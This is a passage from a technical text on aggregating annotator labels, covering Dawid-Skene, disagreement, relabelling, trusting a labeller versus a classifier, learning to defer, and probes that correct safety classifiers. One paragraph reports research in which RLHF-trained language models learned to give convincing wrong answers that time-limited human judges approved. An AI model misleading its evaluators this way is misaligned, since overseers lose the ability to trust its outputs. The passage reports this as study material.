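Majority vote is the simplest way to combine labels. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time on a two-class task and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But majority vote gives every labeller equal weight, including one who clicks at random and one who consistently applies a rule backwards.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that weighs labellers by their apparent reliability. It was designed for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patient when nobody knows the correct assessment. The model gives each labeller *k* a confusion matrix, a table whose entry *π*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the labeller writes class *j* when the true class is *i*. The model also includes the frequency *p*(*i*) of each class *i*.

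If we knew the true classes, we could fill in these matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could work out the probable true classes. Since we know neither, the procedure alternates between them:

1. Give each input a provisional class, usually the majority label.
2. Estimate *p* and every labeller's matrix by counting labels against the provisional classes.
3. For each input, multiply *p*(*i*) by the probability *π*ₖ(*i*, *j*) of the label that each labeller gave. Do this for every class *i*, then scale the results so that they sum to one.
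4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as fractional counts, and stop when they barely change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label four messages as a violation (V) or allowed (A):

| Message | Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority | Probability of V after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | V | A | V | 0.5 |
| 2 | V | A | V | V | 1 |
| 3 | A | V | A | A | 0 |
| 4 | V | A | A | A | 0.5 |

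The majority labels make messages 1 and 2 violations, so *p* is 0.5 for each class. Counting against those labels gives the matrices. With two classes, two numbers per labeller are enough:

| Labeller | Writes V when the class is V | Writes V when the class is A |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 of 2 = 1 | 1 of 2 = 0.5 |
| Ben | 1 of 2 = 0.5 | 1 of 2 = 0.5 |
| Cara | 1 of 2 = 0.5 | 0 of 2 = 0 |

For message 4, the product for "violation" is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the product for "allowed" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125. The message therefore has an even chance of being a violation, although two of the three labellers allowed it. Message 1 also has an even chance, because Ana and Cara each gave it the same label as message 4, and Ben writes V equally often for both classes. The majority labels for the two messages differed only because of Ben's vote.

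By the second pass, the model treats its labels for messages 2 and 3 as certain. Ben got both wrong, so his vote now counts as evidence for the opposite class. The probability of a violation falls to 0.25 for message 1 and rises to 0.75 for message 4, which overturns both majority labels. Further passes bring Ben's estimated accuracy down to zero.

Four messages are too few to support that conclusion. Labellers need to have labelled many more inputs in common, and practitioners often add small imaginary counts to each matrix so that an estimate of zero doesn't produce certainty. With enough data, the same method can identify a labeller who has swapped two classes and still make use of their labels. The panel can also include a classifier as another labeller.

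### Where its assumptions fail

The model assumes that every input has one true class, that labellers' errors are independent given that class, and that each labeller has the same error rates on easy and hard inputs. All three assumptions are less plausible for contested inputs.

Suppose 100 labellers, each 80% accurate on both classes, split 51 to 49 on a message, and the classes are equally common. Each vote multiplies the odds of the label it favours by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a lead of two votes gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A 60–40 split gives odds of more than a trillion to one. This model gives near certainty even when the panel is divided because it cannot represent a message with two defensible labels.

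Labellers' errors are not independent when something in the input misleads several of them, such as a threat disguised as fiction. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when all three misread the same messages. The estimated confusion matrices can also be wrong, because labellers who share a misreading agree with one another and so appear accurate, while a colleague who followed the instructions appears unreliable.

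### Splits that persist

Nie and colleagues screened their workers for carelessness, which could also produce a 50–50 split like the one on the parachute. They couldn't screen by agreement, because they wanted to measure disagreement, so they used control items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier labellers had agreed. For the passages and statements, about 40% of applicants failed an entrance test of five such items. After that, one item in ten was a hidden control, and anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75% had to stop.

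The remaining workers got about 92% of the control items right. Carelessness at that rate might account for eight labels in 100, but not for 50. Different people also gave another 100 labels to each of 200 items in each dataset. The new majority label matched the previous one on 94% of the items from one of the two passage-and-statement datasets and 86% from the other, and the proportions of labels were similar too. So a split like this seems to be a stable property of the item.

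The new labels changed the majority label on 25% of the items from one of these datasets and 32% of those from the other. But the researchers had picked items on which only three of the original five labellers agreed, so these rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole. The changed items make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

A stable split still doesn't prove that both labels are defensible, because half of all readers could make the same mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who drew their 500 items from this collection, addressed this problem by having annotators later judge their own reasons. The four annotators had given 878 different item–label combinations, and they withdrew all their reasons for 129 of these, about 15%. This left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The disagreement therefore included many errors, but some items still had more than one label after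 those errors were removed.

The annotators didn't always agree about what was an error. In one example, the passage says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator first marked this as a contradiction because the passage says 5 or 6 cents. The annotator later rejected that reason, presumably because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label still counted as an error because, under the definition, the person who wrote a label decides whether it is valid.

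Vote counts were only a moderate guide to these errors. A rare label can be a minority reading that the person who chose it would still defend. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the 100 earlier crowdworkers had chosen them, and 35 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. Ranking by the judgments of each annotator's three peers found 47. The researchers conclude that a few trained people are more useful here than a large crowd. They may be right, but the same four annotators also decided what counted as an error, which probably favoured their own judgments.

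### Texts that divide people and models

If some inputs are hard to label because of the input itself or the instructions, models should have trouble with them too. Nie and colleagues found that the language models of 2020 correctly labelled about 90% of the items with the highest human agreement, but did little better than chance on those with the lowest.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with newer models and real research tasks. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen language models and three people labelled every text for one concept, such as whether it showed moral rhetoric or mentioned taxes. All used the same written instructions, and the people did not discuss difficult cases.

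The researchers compared each model's labels with one person's at a time, and counted a text as clear if the other two people agreed on its label. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models matched the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of the others. In the remaining seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

Part of that drop could come from disagreement among the three labellers, since a model has to disagree with at least one of them whenever they split. Disagreement between models is cleaner evidence because it doesn't involve the human labels. In the studies with better agreement, two randomly picked models gave different answers 7.5% of the time on texts where all three labellers agreed and 25% of the time on texts where they split.

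For two of the studies, five specialists labelled 20 texts each, half chosen because the models agreed on them and half because they didn't. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that the models agreed on and 60% on the others. The sample is small, but these results make it less likely that the three original coders struggled only because they lacked expertise.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three labellers (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The labellers were the researchers themselves, relabelling the same texts, so some of the gain may come from a shared understanding that isn't in the instructions. But most of the recent models, which saw only the new written instructions, also agreed with the labellers more. Two of the smaller,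 older models did worse, perhaps because the longer rules were harder to follow.

The researchers conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree. Their results weaken the case for deferring to the human label on texts that divide people, because the model's answer will often match somebody's careful reading. They don't show that the model is right, since a model that learned from human writing may have acquired common human misreadings.

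Ambiguity doesn't explain all the disagreements. A rough calculation from the averages for the studies with better agreement suggests that a typical model contradicted all three people on six or seven of every 100 texts they labelled the same way. Each of those cases is either a model error or a mistake that all three people made, and the comparison doesn't show which.

The texts also came from parliaments, newspapers and archives, and nobody had written them to fool a model. Adversarial inputs can produce the opposite pattern, because an attack that fools several models makes them agree on a wrong answer while people agree on the right one.

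Some texts stay ambiguous whatever instructions labellers are given. When researchers want to estimate how common a category is, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly belong to the category and another 10 are ambiguous, the share lies between 30% and 40%.

### Another label or a new input

Repeated labels cost money that could pay for labels on new inputs. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis examined this choice in *Get Another Label?* (2008). The arithmetic of majority vote shows what is at stake. Here is what a budget of 3,000 labels buys on a two-class task if errors are independent:

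| Accuracy of each labeller | Wrong labels among 3,000 inputs labelled once | Wrong labels among 1,000 inputs labelled three times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 (5%) | about 7 (0.7%) |
| 80% | 600 (20%) | 104 (10.4%) |
| 60% | 1,200 (40%) | 352 (35.2%) |

When labellers are very accurate, repeated labelling has few errors to remove, so labelling new inputs is usually better. At 80% accuracy, a majority vote of three labellers roughly halves the error rate, but the classifier gets a third as many inputs. At 60%, three votes are too few to help much. Sheng and colleagues found that repetition can be worthwhile when labels are noisy, particularly when an algorithm chooses which inputs to repeat.

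Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) proposed such a rule for medical images and called the approach active label cleaning. It scores each input by the classifier's loss on the current label minus the entropy of the classifier's prediction. If the label is "dog" and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the loss is 3.0, the entropy is 0.2 and the score is 2.8. If the classifier gives each class 0.5, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69 and the score is zero. The rule therefore sends an input back when the label looks wrong and the input looks easy. It can't find a wrong label if the classifier confidently predicts the same label.

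*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) ranks labelled and unlabelled inputs together, so each round can collect a second label for one message and a first label for another. It works with any classifier.

These methods all treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind ordinary active learning: each input has one true label, the labeller always supplies it, and every label costs the same. Work on relabelling has relaxed the last two assumptions but has generally kept the assumption of one true label.

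That assumption affects which inputs an algorithm selects for labelling. Uncertainty sampling would keep requesting labels for items like the parachute, much as it did for the unlearnable questions about pictures, but here a good classifier's predictions should stay uncertain. Gruber and colleagues argue that classical uncertainty rules are unsuitable for this reason. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test a replacement.

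Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, tested a rule for choosing which inputs several people should label. They trained a model to predict how much labellers would disagree about an input, then selected the inputs where this predicted human entropy differed most from the classifier's own entropy. If labellers are likely to split evenly between two classes and the classifier also gives each class 0.5, the difference is zero and the input has low priority. If the classifier instead gives one class 0.98, its entropy is only 0.1, compared with a predicted 0.69 for the labellers, so the input is sent to them.

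This approach needed at least 24% fewer annotations, on average across several datasets, than the methods it was compared with. It requires some inputs with several labels at the start, because a model can't learn to predict disagreement from single labels. A team could reasonably spend part of its first budget on repeat labels just to find out how much its labellers differ.

It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between labellers is error. According to Gruber and colleagues, most studies assume either that all variation is noise or that all of it is meaningful. They also point out a circularity: researchers infer that a task is subjective because labellers disagree, then treat the disagreement as meaningful because the task is subjective. Researchers can avoid this by asking labellers directly, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did in a second round where labellers judged the reasons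 given for the labels. But each labeller needed about 26 hours to label and explain the 500 items, and another 15 hours to judge the reasons.

### What happens when projects discard disagreement

Many projects avoid the problem by keeping only inputs on which labellers agree. The adversarial writing projects described earlier had a good reason to do this. Even a classifier that had learned exactly how people's labels split on every input would have a loss of 0.69 where they split evenly between two classes, and close to zero where everyone agrees. A search for the inputs with the highest loss would therefore find the most ambiguous ones, from which the classifier has nothing left to learn.

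But the filter may remove too much. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, asked whether a model trained on filtered adversarial data becomes too confident about ambiguous inputs. They trained the same kind of network on about 943,000 ordinary passage-and-statement pairs, on about 163,000 adversarial ones from the Adversarial NLI project, and on both together. They compared each model's predictions with the 100 labels per item that Nie, Zhou and Bansal had collected.

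All three versions were about equally accurate at every level of human agreement. But the network trained only on adversarial data gave extreme probabilities much more often, and its probabilities were further from the human proportions, especially on items that divided people. It was also worse calibrated among answers given with more than 80% confidence, clearly on one test set and only marginally on the other. The network trained on both collections did not have this problem.

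Li and Michael suspect the agreement filter is responsible, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The adversarial passages also differed in style from the test items, although that difference might be expected to lower accuracy too. The writers may have avoided ambiguous statements in the first place, to be sure of fooling the model. The combined collection contained nearly six times as many ordinary examples as adversarial ones, so it isn't clear how few ordinary examples would have been enough.

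A direct test would be to train one network on the filtered data and another on the same data with the disputed items restored, using soft labels. Until someone runs this test, it seems sensible to keep the disputed items and all their labels, even if the first version of the classifier doesn't use them. Storage is cheap, and once a project discards the individual votes, nobody can tell a 3–2 decision from a unanimous one.

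### When the choice of labellers changes the answer

For categories such as offensiveness, more labels may give a precise answer that still depends on whom the team asked. Suppose 30% of one group and 60% of another consider a joke offensive. If 80% of a panel comes from the less offended group, about 36% of the panel will call the joke offensive, and the majority label will be "not offensive". If the proportions are reversed, the figure rises to 54% and the majority label becomes "offensive". Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not correct this difference.

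The Dawid–Skene model can make this worse. If most labellers belong to one group, it tends to treat their shared view as the truth and record the other group's consistent disagreement as a high error rate. Each labeller's confusion matrix would then measure how much they differ from the majority, though it looks like a measure of competence.

Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset (2023) to make such differences visible. It contains conversations between people and a chatbot, each with safety ratings from a large and varied set of raters. The dataset keeps the individual ratings and the raters' demographic details, so researchers can compare groups before deciding whether to merge their ratings.

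Balancing a panel by age, gender or ethnicity doesn't guarantee a range of opinions. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite evidence that demographic traits alone don't capture the diversity of views. Their method chooses labellers as well as inputs, and represents each labeller by what they have labelled and how. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, also choose the labeller, using a network with a separate output for each person. The network can predict that one labeller will object to a joke and another won't, without treating either prediction as a mistake.

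These methods can widen the range of views in the data, but a moderation system still has to allow the joke or remove it. If the written policy specifies whose reaction counts, such as that of the people the joke is about, the team can recruit labellers from that group. If it doesn't, whoever recruits the panel decides whose reaction counts, possibly without noticing.

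## When to trust the labeller and when the classifier

Some human labels will contradict the classifier, and the team must then decide which answer to use for training. The Dawid–Skene model can treat the classifier as another labeller, but it would use only the class the classifier chose and ignore the probability it assigned. A probability of 0.99 for "violation" should be harder to overrule than a probability of 0.55.

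### The odds rule

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a calibrated classifier gives A a probability of *p*, meaning that A is correct in a share *p* of such cases. A labeller who is right with probability *h*, whichever class is correct, then chooses B. The probability of this choice is 1 − *h* if the true class is A and *h* if it is B.

Suppose also that the errors are independent: once we know the true class, the classifier's output gives no further information about whether the labeller will be wrong. Bayes' rule then multiplies the classifier's odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

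odds for A = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)/*h*

The odds favour the classifier exactly when *p* is greater than *h*. With *p* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.90, they are 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1, which means the classifier has a 68% probability of being right. A team that kept the classifier's answer in every such case would be wrong about one time in three.

Each further independent labeller who chooses B divides the odds by nine again, so after three labellers the classifier's answer has a probability of only 2.5%. But the votes would look the same if the three always made the same mistakes, in which case the second and third labels would add nothing and the probability would stay at 68%.

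The result also changes if someone built the input to fool the classifier. If the classifier's 0.95 answers are right only half the time on such inputs, the correct value of *p* is 0.5, and after a single contrary label its answer has only a 10% chance of being right. Usually the team can't be sure that an input is an attack. If one in ten inputs scored 0.95 is an attack, *p* is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, and the classifier and the labeller are about equally likely to be right.

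Labellers are often better at recognising one class than the other. For example, a moderator might miss 30% of disguised violations but wrongly flag only 2% of harmless messages. If the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.8 and the moderator allows the message, the odds of a violation are 4 × 0.30/0.98, or about 1.22, which is a probability of 55%. If the classifier gives "allowed" a probability of 0.8 and the moderator flags the message, the odds that it should be allowed are 4 × 0.02/0.70, or about 0.11, which is a probability of 10%. The team should usually accept this moderator's flags but be less ready to accept their approvals.

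*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives the rule for any number of classes. It is the Dawid–Skene calculation for a single labeller, with the classifier's calibrated probabilities in place of the class frequencies. In one example, a person labels a picture of a bear "dog". The classifier gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, calibration lowers this to 0.78, and combining it with the person's label lowers it further to 0.74.

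With many classes, the classifier's other probabilities matter too, so comparing *p* with *h* is not enough. Suppose there are ten classes, the labeller is right 90% of the time and spreads errors evenly, and the classifier gives "bear" 0.95. A label of "dog" lowers the probability of "bear" to 66% if the classifier spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other nine classes, but to 19% if it gives all 0.05 to "dog". A labeller who errs picks any given wrong class only one time in nine, so a label that matches the classifier's second choice is unlikely to be a mistake.

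### Why overall accuracy misleads

Often a team knows only how accurate the classifier and the labeller are on average. Suppose the classifier is 99% accurate and the labeller 95% accurate on a two-class task, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 5.9% of inputs. The classifier is right in 84% of those disagreements, so a team with only these averages might side with it every time.

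In the next table, the classifier is more accurate than the labeller overall but much less accurate on a small group of inputs. Of 20,000 inputs, 200 are adversarial, and the classifier gets half of those wrong. It also gets 100 of the ordinary inputs wrong, so its overall accuracy is still 99%. The labeller is 95% accurate on both groups.

| Inputs | Disagreements | Classifier right | Labeller right |
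|---|---|---|---|
| 19,800 ordinary | 1,080 | 985 (91%) | 95 (9%) |
| 200 adversarial | 100 | 5 (5%) | 95 (95%) |
| All 20,000 | 1,180 | 990 (84%) | 190 (16%) |

If the team always sided with the classifier, it would reject 95 correct labels on adversarial inputs, half of all the available corrections. Always siding with the labeller would be worse overall because it would add 990 wrong labels. To decide which to trust, the team needs accuracy figures for the kind of input in dispute.

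### Accuracy on similar inputs

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared 13 classifiers with crowdworkers on photographs from CIFAR-10. Overall, the classifiers were between 84.5% and 90.0% accurate, and individual people about 82%. But people did better than the classifiers on photographs where the classifiers had low confidence.

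The researchers then replaced a classifier's low-confidence answers with one person's labels. This raised one standard classifier's accuracy from 85% to 90%, although the person's labels alone were 82% accurate. When the replacement answers came from the most helpful of the other classifiers, accuracy rose by about two points. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using accuracy on the test images, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

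Measuring accuracy for narrow groups takes many test inputs, however, and someone has to establish the right answers first. If a labeller gets 45 of 50 test inputs right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. That is too wide to show whether to trust the labeller over a classifier answer at 0.90. A few large groups, chosen before anyone looks at the results, are probably more useful than dozens of small ones.

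### Calibration on similar inputs

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their probabilities usually need adjusting before they go into the odds rule. Kerrigan and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. With ten labelled images, this reduced one network's calibration error from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 images reduced it hardly any further.

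They also varied the temperature, which changed a classifier's confidence but not the classes it chose. When the classifier was overconfident, the combination's error rate approached that of the classifier alone, because a human label could seldom outweigh the classifier's probabilities. When it was underconfident, the error rate approached that of the human labeller alone. So two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in how much they gain from a human label.

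Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration on attacks. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers with 0.95 confidence and 950 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. Forty of those inputs could be attacks on which it was right only 20 times, if it was right on 930 of the other 960. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it treats every 0.95 score alike. Calibrating separately for attacks would help, but only if the team can recognise them.

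### Independence of errors

A person's disagreement is most informative when people and classifiers make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured how closely pairs of them matched, where unrelated answers would score about 50%. Two classifiers scored 59% or more, even when trained on different people's labels, while a classifier and a person scored 46% to 49%. A second classifier's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the first is right than a person's agreement.

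Human and classifier errors can still be dependent on some inputs. In the same study, people and classifiers both did worse on photographs that people took longer to label or disagreed about. People and classifiers can also share a misreading that the classifier learned from its training labels. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two image collections. They also cite earlier work showing that a rule that assumes independence can choose the right class even when the assumption is false. But the rule's probabilities may then be too extreme.

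Labellers' errors may also depend on what the team shows them. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) had participants review a simulated classifier's labels for photographs and change any they thought wrong. The researchers varied which photographs people saw and how the screen displayed the classifier's confidence. Participants who saw only photographs with high classifier confidence changed significantly fewer labels and reported more trust in the classifier. Active learning usually shows people the cases the classifier is least certain about, which could make them trust the classifier too little.

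When a labeller sometimes copies the classifier's answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than an independent labeller's, but their disagreement is just as informative because they disagree only when they have looked at the input. Suppose a labeller accepts the classifier's answer without looking half the time and is otherwise 90% accurate. If the classifier's answer has a 95% chance of being correct, the labeller's agreement raises that to 97%, whereas agreement from an independent labeller would raise it to 99.4%. The labeller also corrects only 45% of the classifier's errors instead of 90%. The simplest precaution is to collect the human label before revealing the classifier's answer.

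### Time, expertise and information

A labeller's accuracy depends partly on their working conditions. The single labels that Kerrigan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 were wrong 4.6% of the time, and those that Liu and colleagues used were wrong about 18% of the time. The photographs came from different parts of the same collection, so most of the gap probably comes from how the labels were collected. A team therefore shouldn't take *h* from another project, even one with similar inputs.

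People may also have information that the classifier lacks. A doctor can read the patient's records or order another test, and a moderator can look at the earlier messages in a conversation. This is a good reason to prefer a human label if the labeller had time to use the information and it was reliable. A moderator may read a user's explanation of why a request is harmless, but that explanation may be part of the attack.

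### Whom the input was built to fool

When a classifier is under attack, there is more reason to rely on people, because small perturbations that fool an ordinary network seldom change the label people give. But some inputs can be optimised to fool people, even when nobody intends it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, rewards answers that people approve of, so it can also reward wrong answers that look convincing.

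In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They approved more answers after the model was trained with RLHF, although it had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The time limit matters because someone with an afternoon to test a program might have found the error.

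A labeller's approval is weak evidence when the labeller also approves many wrong answers. Suppose a classifier gives an answer a probability of 0.8 of being incorrect, and a labeller judges it correct. If the labeller is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers, the probability that the answer is incorrect falls to 31%. But if the labeller approves 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, the odds that it is incorrect are 4 × 0.6/0.9, a probability of 73%. Running the code or checking the source text would be better than relying on either the labeller or the classifier.

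It is often unclear whether an input was optimised to fool the classifier or the labeller. A request disguised as fiction may have got past the classifier because an attacker tried hundreds of versions, but the same story may also persuade a hurried labeller. Evidence about the source, such as a burst of near-identical requests from one account, helps identify the target.

### Facts and judgements

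Some classes are facts that somebody can check. For example, a biopsy can show whether a mole is malignant, even if the doctor and the classifier are both wrong. No such test exists for whether readers find a remark insulting. People's reactions define that class, which is a reason to favour the labeller's judgement but not to accept it automatically.

That works for a large panel but not for a single person. If 60% of readers find a remark insulting, a randomly chosen reader will disagree with the majority 40% of the time, so *h* is only 0.6 if the label should record the majority's view. A calibrated classifier that gives the opposite answer a probability of 0.8 would be right 73% of the time. The individual label still accurately records how one reader reacted, and a soft label can keep it.

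When a company's written policy defines the class, whoever is responsible for that policy has the last word.

### Combining human labels with the classifier's probabilities

Each of these criteria affects a number in the odds rule, and a team can estimate some of those numbers from data. Kerrigan and colleagues, for example, estimated a temperature for the classifier and a confusion matrix for the person. Ten examples are far too few to fill in a matrix of 100 or 256 entries, so they started from a matrix in which the person was about as accurate as the classifier had been on its training data. They then used the examples to adjust this matrix.

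Their combinations made fewer errors than either the person or the classifier:

| Images | Classifier's error rate | Person's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| Distorted photographs in 16 classes | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination depended on the classifier's probabilities. When the researchers replaced them with the classifier's chosen class and a second confusion matrix, the combination failed to beat the better of the labeller and the classifier on CIFAR-10. When only two votes are available and they disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong unless at least one comes with a measure of confidence.

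Kerrigan and colleagues also estimated the temperature and matrix without any true labels, by extending the Dawid–Skene model. This required more human labels, but the combination still beat both the labeller and the classifier. Steyvers and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, added people's own confidence ratings, which improved the results. They also showed that a person and a classifier can help each other even when one is more accurate, but that the accuracy gap must be smaller when their confidence is more strongly correlated. Both studies used images, and the distortions in the second collection were noise, not attacks.

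*ActiveLab* takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the labellers' votes. A labeller's weight is 1 − (1 − *g*)/(1 − *b*), where *g* is how often they agree with others who labelled the same inputs, and *b* is how often always guessing the most common class would match the consensus label. The classifier's weight uses the same formula, but replaces *g* with how often the classifier agrees with the consensus label. *ActiveLab* then multiplies the classifier's weight by the square root of the average number of labels per input.

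Suppose *b* is 0.6, a labeller agrees with colleagues 90% of the time, and the classifier agrees with the consensus 95% of the time. With an average of 1.44 labels per input, the weights are 0.75 for the labeller and 1.05 for the classifier. If the classifier gives A a probability of 95% and one labeller chooses B, the weighted average gives A 60%, compared with 68% under the odds rule. If a second labeller with the same agreement rate also chooses B, the average gives A 45%, while the odds rule gives 19%. Averaging is more cautious, which is a disadvantage when errors are independent but gives some protection when they are not.

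*ActiveLab* also adds one uniform guess to the average, so that inputs with few labels look less certain. It then sends the least certain inputs for another label. It recalibrates the classifier in every round, because an overconfident classifier would choose the wrong inputs and retrain on the results. In tests with real labels for CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated labels for robot sensor data, it produced more accurate classifiers than the other selection methods. On the robot data, repeat labels mattered most when labellers were wrong more than 20% of the time.

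The weights are the same for every input, so a classifier with a good overall record keeps a high weight even on attacks. They can also undervalue a skilled labeller when one class is rare. If 98% of the consensus labels are "allowed", a labeller who agrees with colleagues 97% of the time gets a weight of −0.5 under the published formula, even if they recognise violations better than anyone else.

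### Learning when to defer

A moderation system can't ask a person about every message, so it has to decide whose answer to use before the person has given one. The older approach, rejection learning, lets a classifier pass on any case for a fixed penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace the fixed penalty with the person's expected error on that case, and call this learning to defer. The total to minimise is:

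Σ [(1 − *s*) × classifier's loss + *s* × person's loss]

Here *s* is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. If the person's loss were the same on every case, this would reduce to rejection learning.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the classifier should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a decision-maker is unfair to one group, the system should defer less often on that group's cases. The researchers tested these ideas with partly simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

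*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats deferral as an extra class. The loss for each training example is cross-entropy on the true class, plus −ln *q* if the expert's label is correct, where *q* is the probability the system assigns to "defer".

Suppose a message is a violation with probability 0.7, and an expert is right about such messages 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "violation", "allowed" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which scales to 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44 so that they sum to one. The output for "defer" is the highest, so the system defers. In general, it defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's top probability. This is the same comparison between *p* and *h*, made before anyone knows the expert's label.

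A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier has a linear boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably won't separate the classes in either. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can be fitted to the smaller group, because the expert handles the larger one.

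Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) report in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the advantage of joint training shrinks as the classifier becomes more capable. They proved limits on the worst-case gap and found the same trend on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert. When the expert had labelled only a small part of the data, separate training did better, because the classifier could still learn from the rest. A team with a large classifier and few expert labels may therefore lose little by using separate training, which is simpler.

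Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the loss gives the best deferral rule if the system can represent any function, but real systems can't. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimising this loss, or several of its successors, within a limited family of models may not find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even if the family contains one.

Deferral, like most selection rules, misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, so random checks are still necessary. If the classifier assigns "allowed" a probability of 0.99 for a disguised violation, and the moderators' estimated accuracy is 0.95, the system won't send the case to a moderator.

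### Finding out where the expert errs

Learning to defer requires knowing where the expert makes mistakes, and finding out takes expert time. Charusaie and colleagues propose an active learning algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements, which applies disagreement-based active learning to rules that predict which inputs the expert will get wrong. It tests these rules by comparing the expert's answers with the true labels. It then uses a rule that passes to estimate the expert's errors on other inputs, and trains the classifier and the deferral rule from those estimates.

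For a target error *e*, the number of expert labels needed grows roughly as log(1/*e*), compared with about 1/*e*² for randomly chosen inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving is similar to that in searching for a threshold on a line, and it depends on similarly strong assumptions. One of the candidate rules must predict the expert's errors perfectly, and some available combination of classifier and deferral rule must make no errors.

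A radiologist who always misses one type of fracture might come close to meeting the first assumption, but one who makes occasional mistakes because of tiredness would not. The algorithm needed fewer expert labels than the alternatives in a test on invented data with one feature between 0 and 1. The expert in that test was always wrong above 0.3 and always right below it, and real labellers are much less predictable.

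### Estimating when a safety classifier is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate the classifier's errors rather than the expert's. They start with a trained safety classifier and examples labelled according to the policy a company wants to enforce. They then train a probe, a small model that uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong under that policy. If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the answer.

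The method uses one probe for "safe" answers and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" answer means the classifier missed something harmful, and a wrong "unsafe" answer means it blocked something harmless. These two errors may have quite different signs. Two probes gave better agreement with the policy than one in all 60 paired comparisons, with average gains between 0.8 and 5.3 percentage points.

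Sandoval and Topcu tested three published safety classifiers on two collections of prompts and responses:

| Collection and classifier | Agreement with the policy | Missed unsafe items caught | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
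| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

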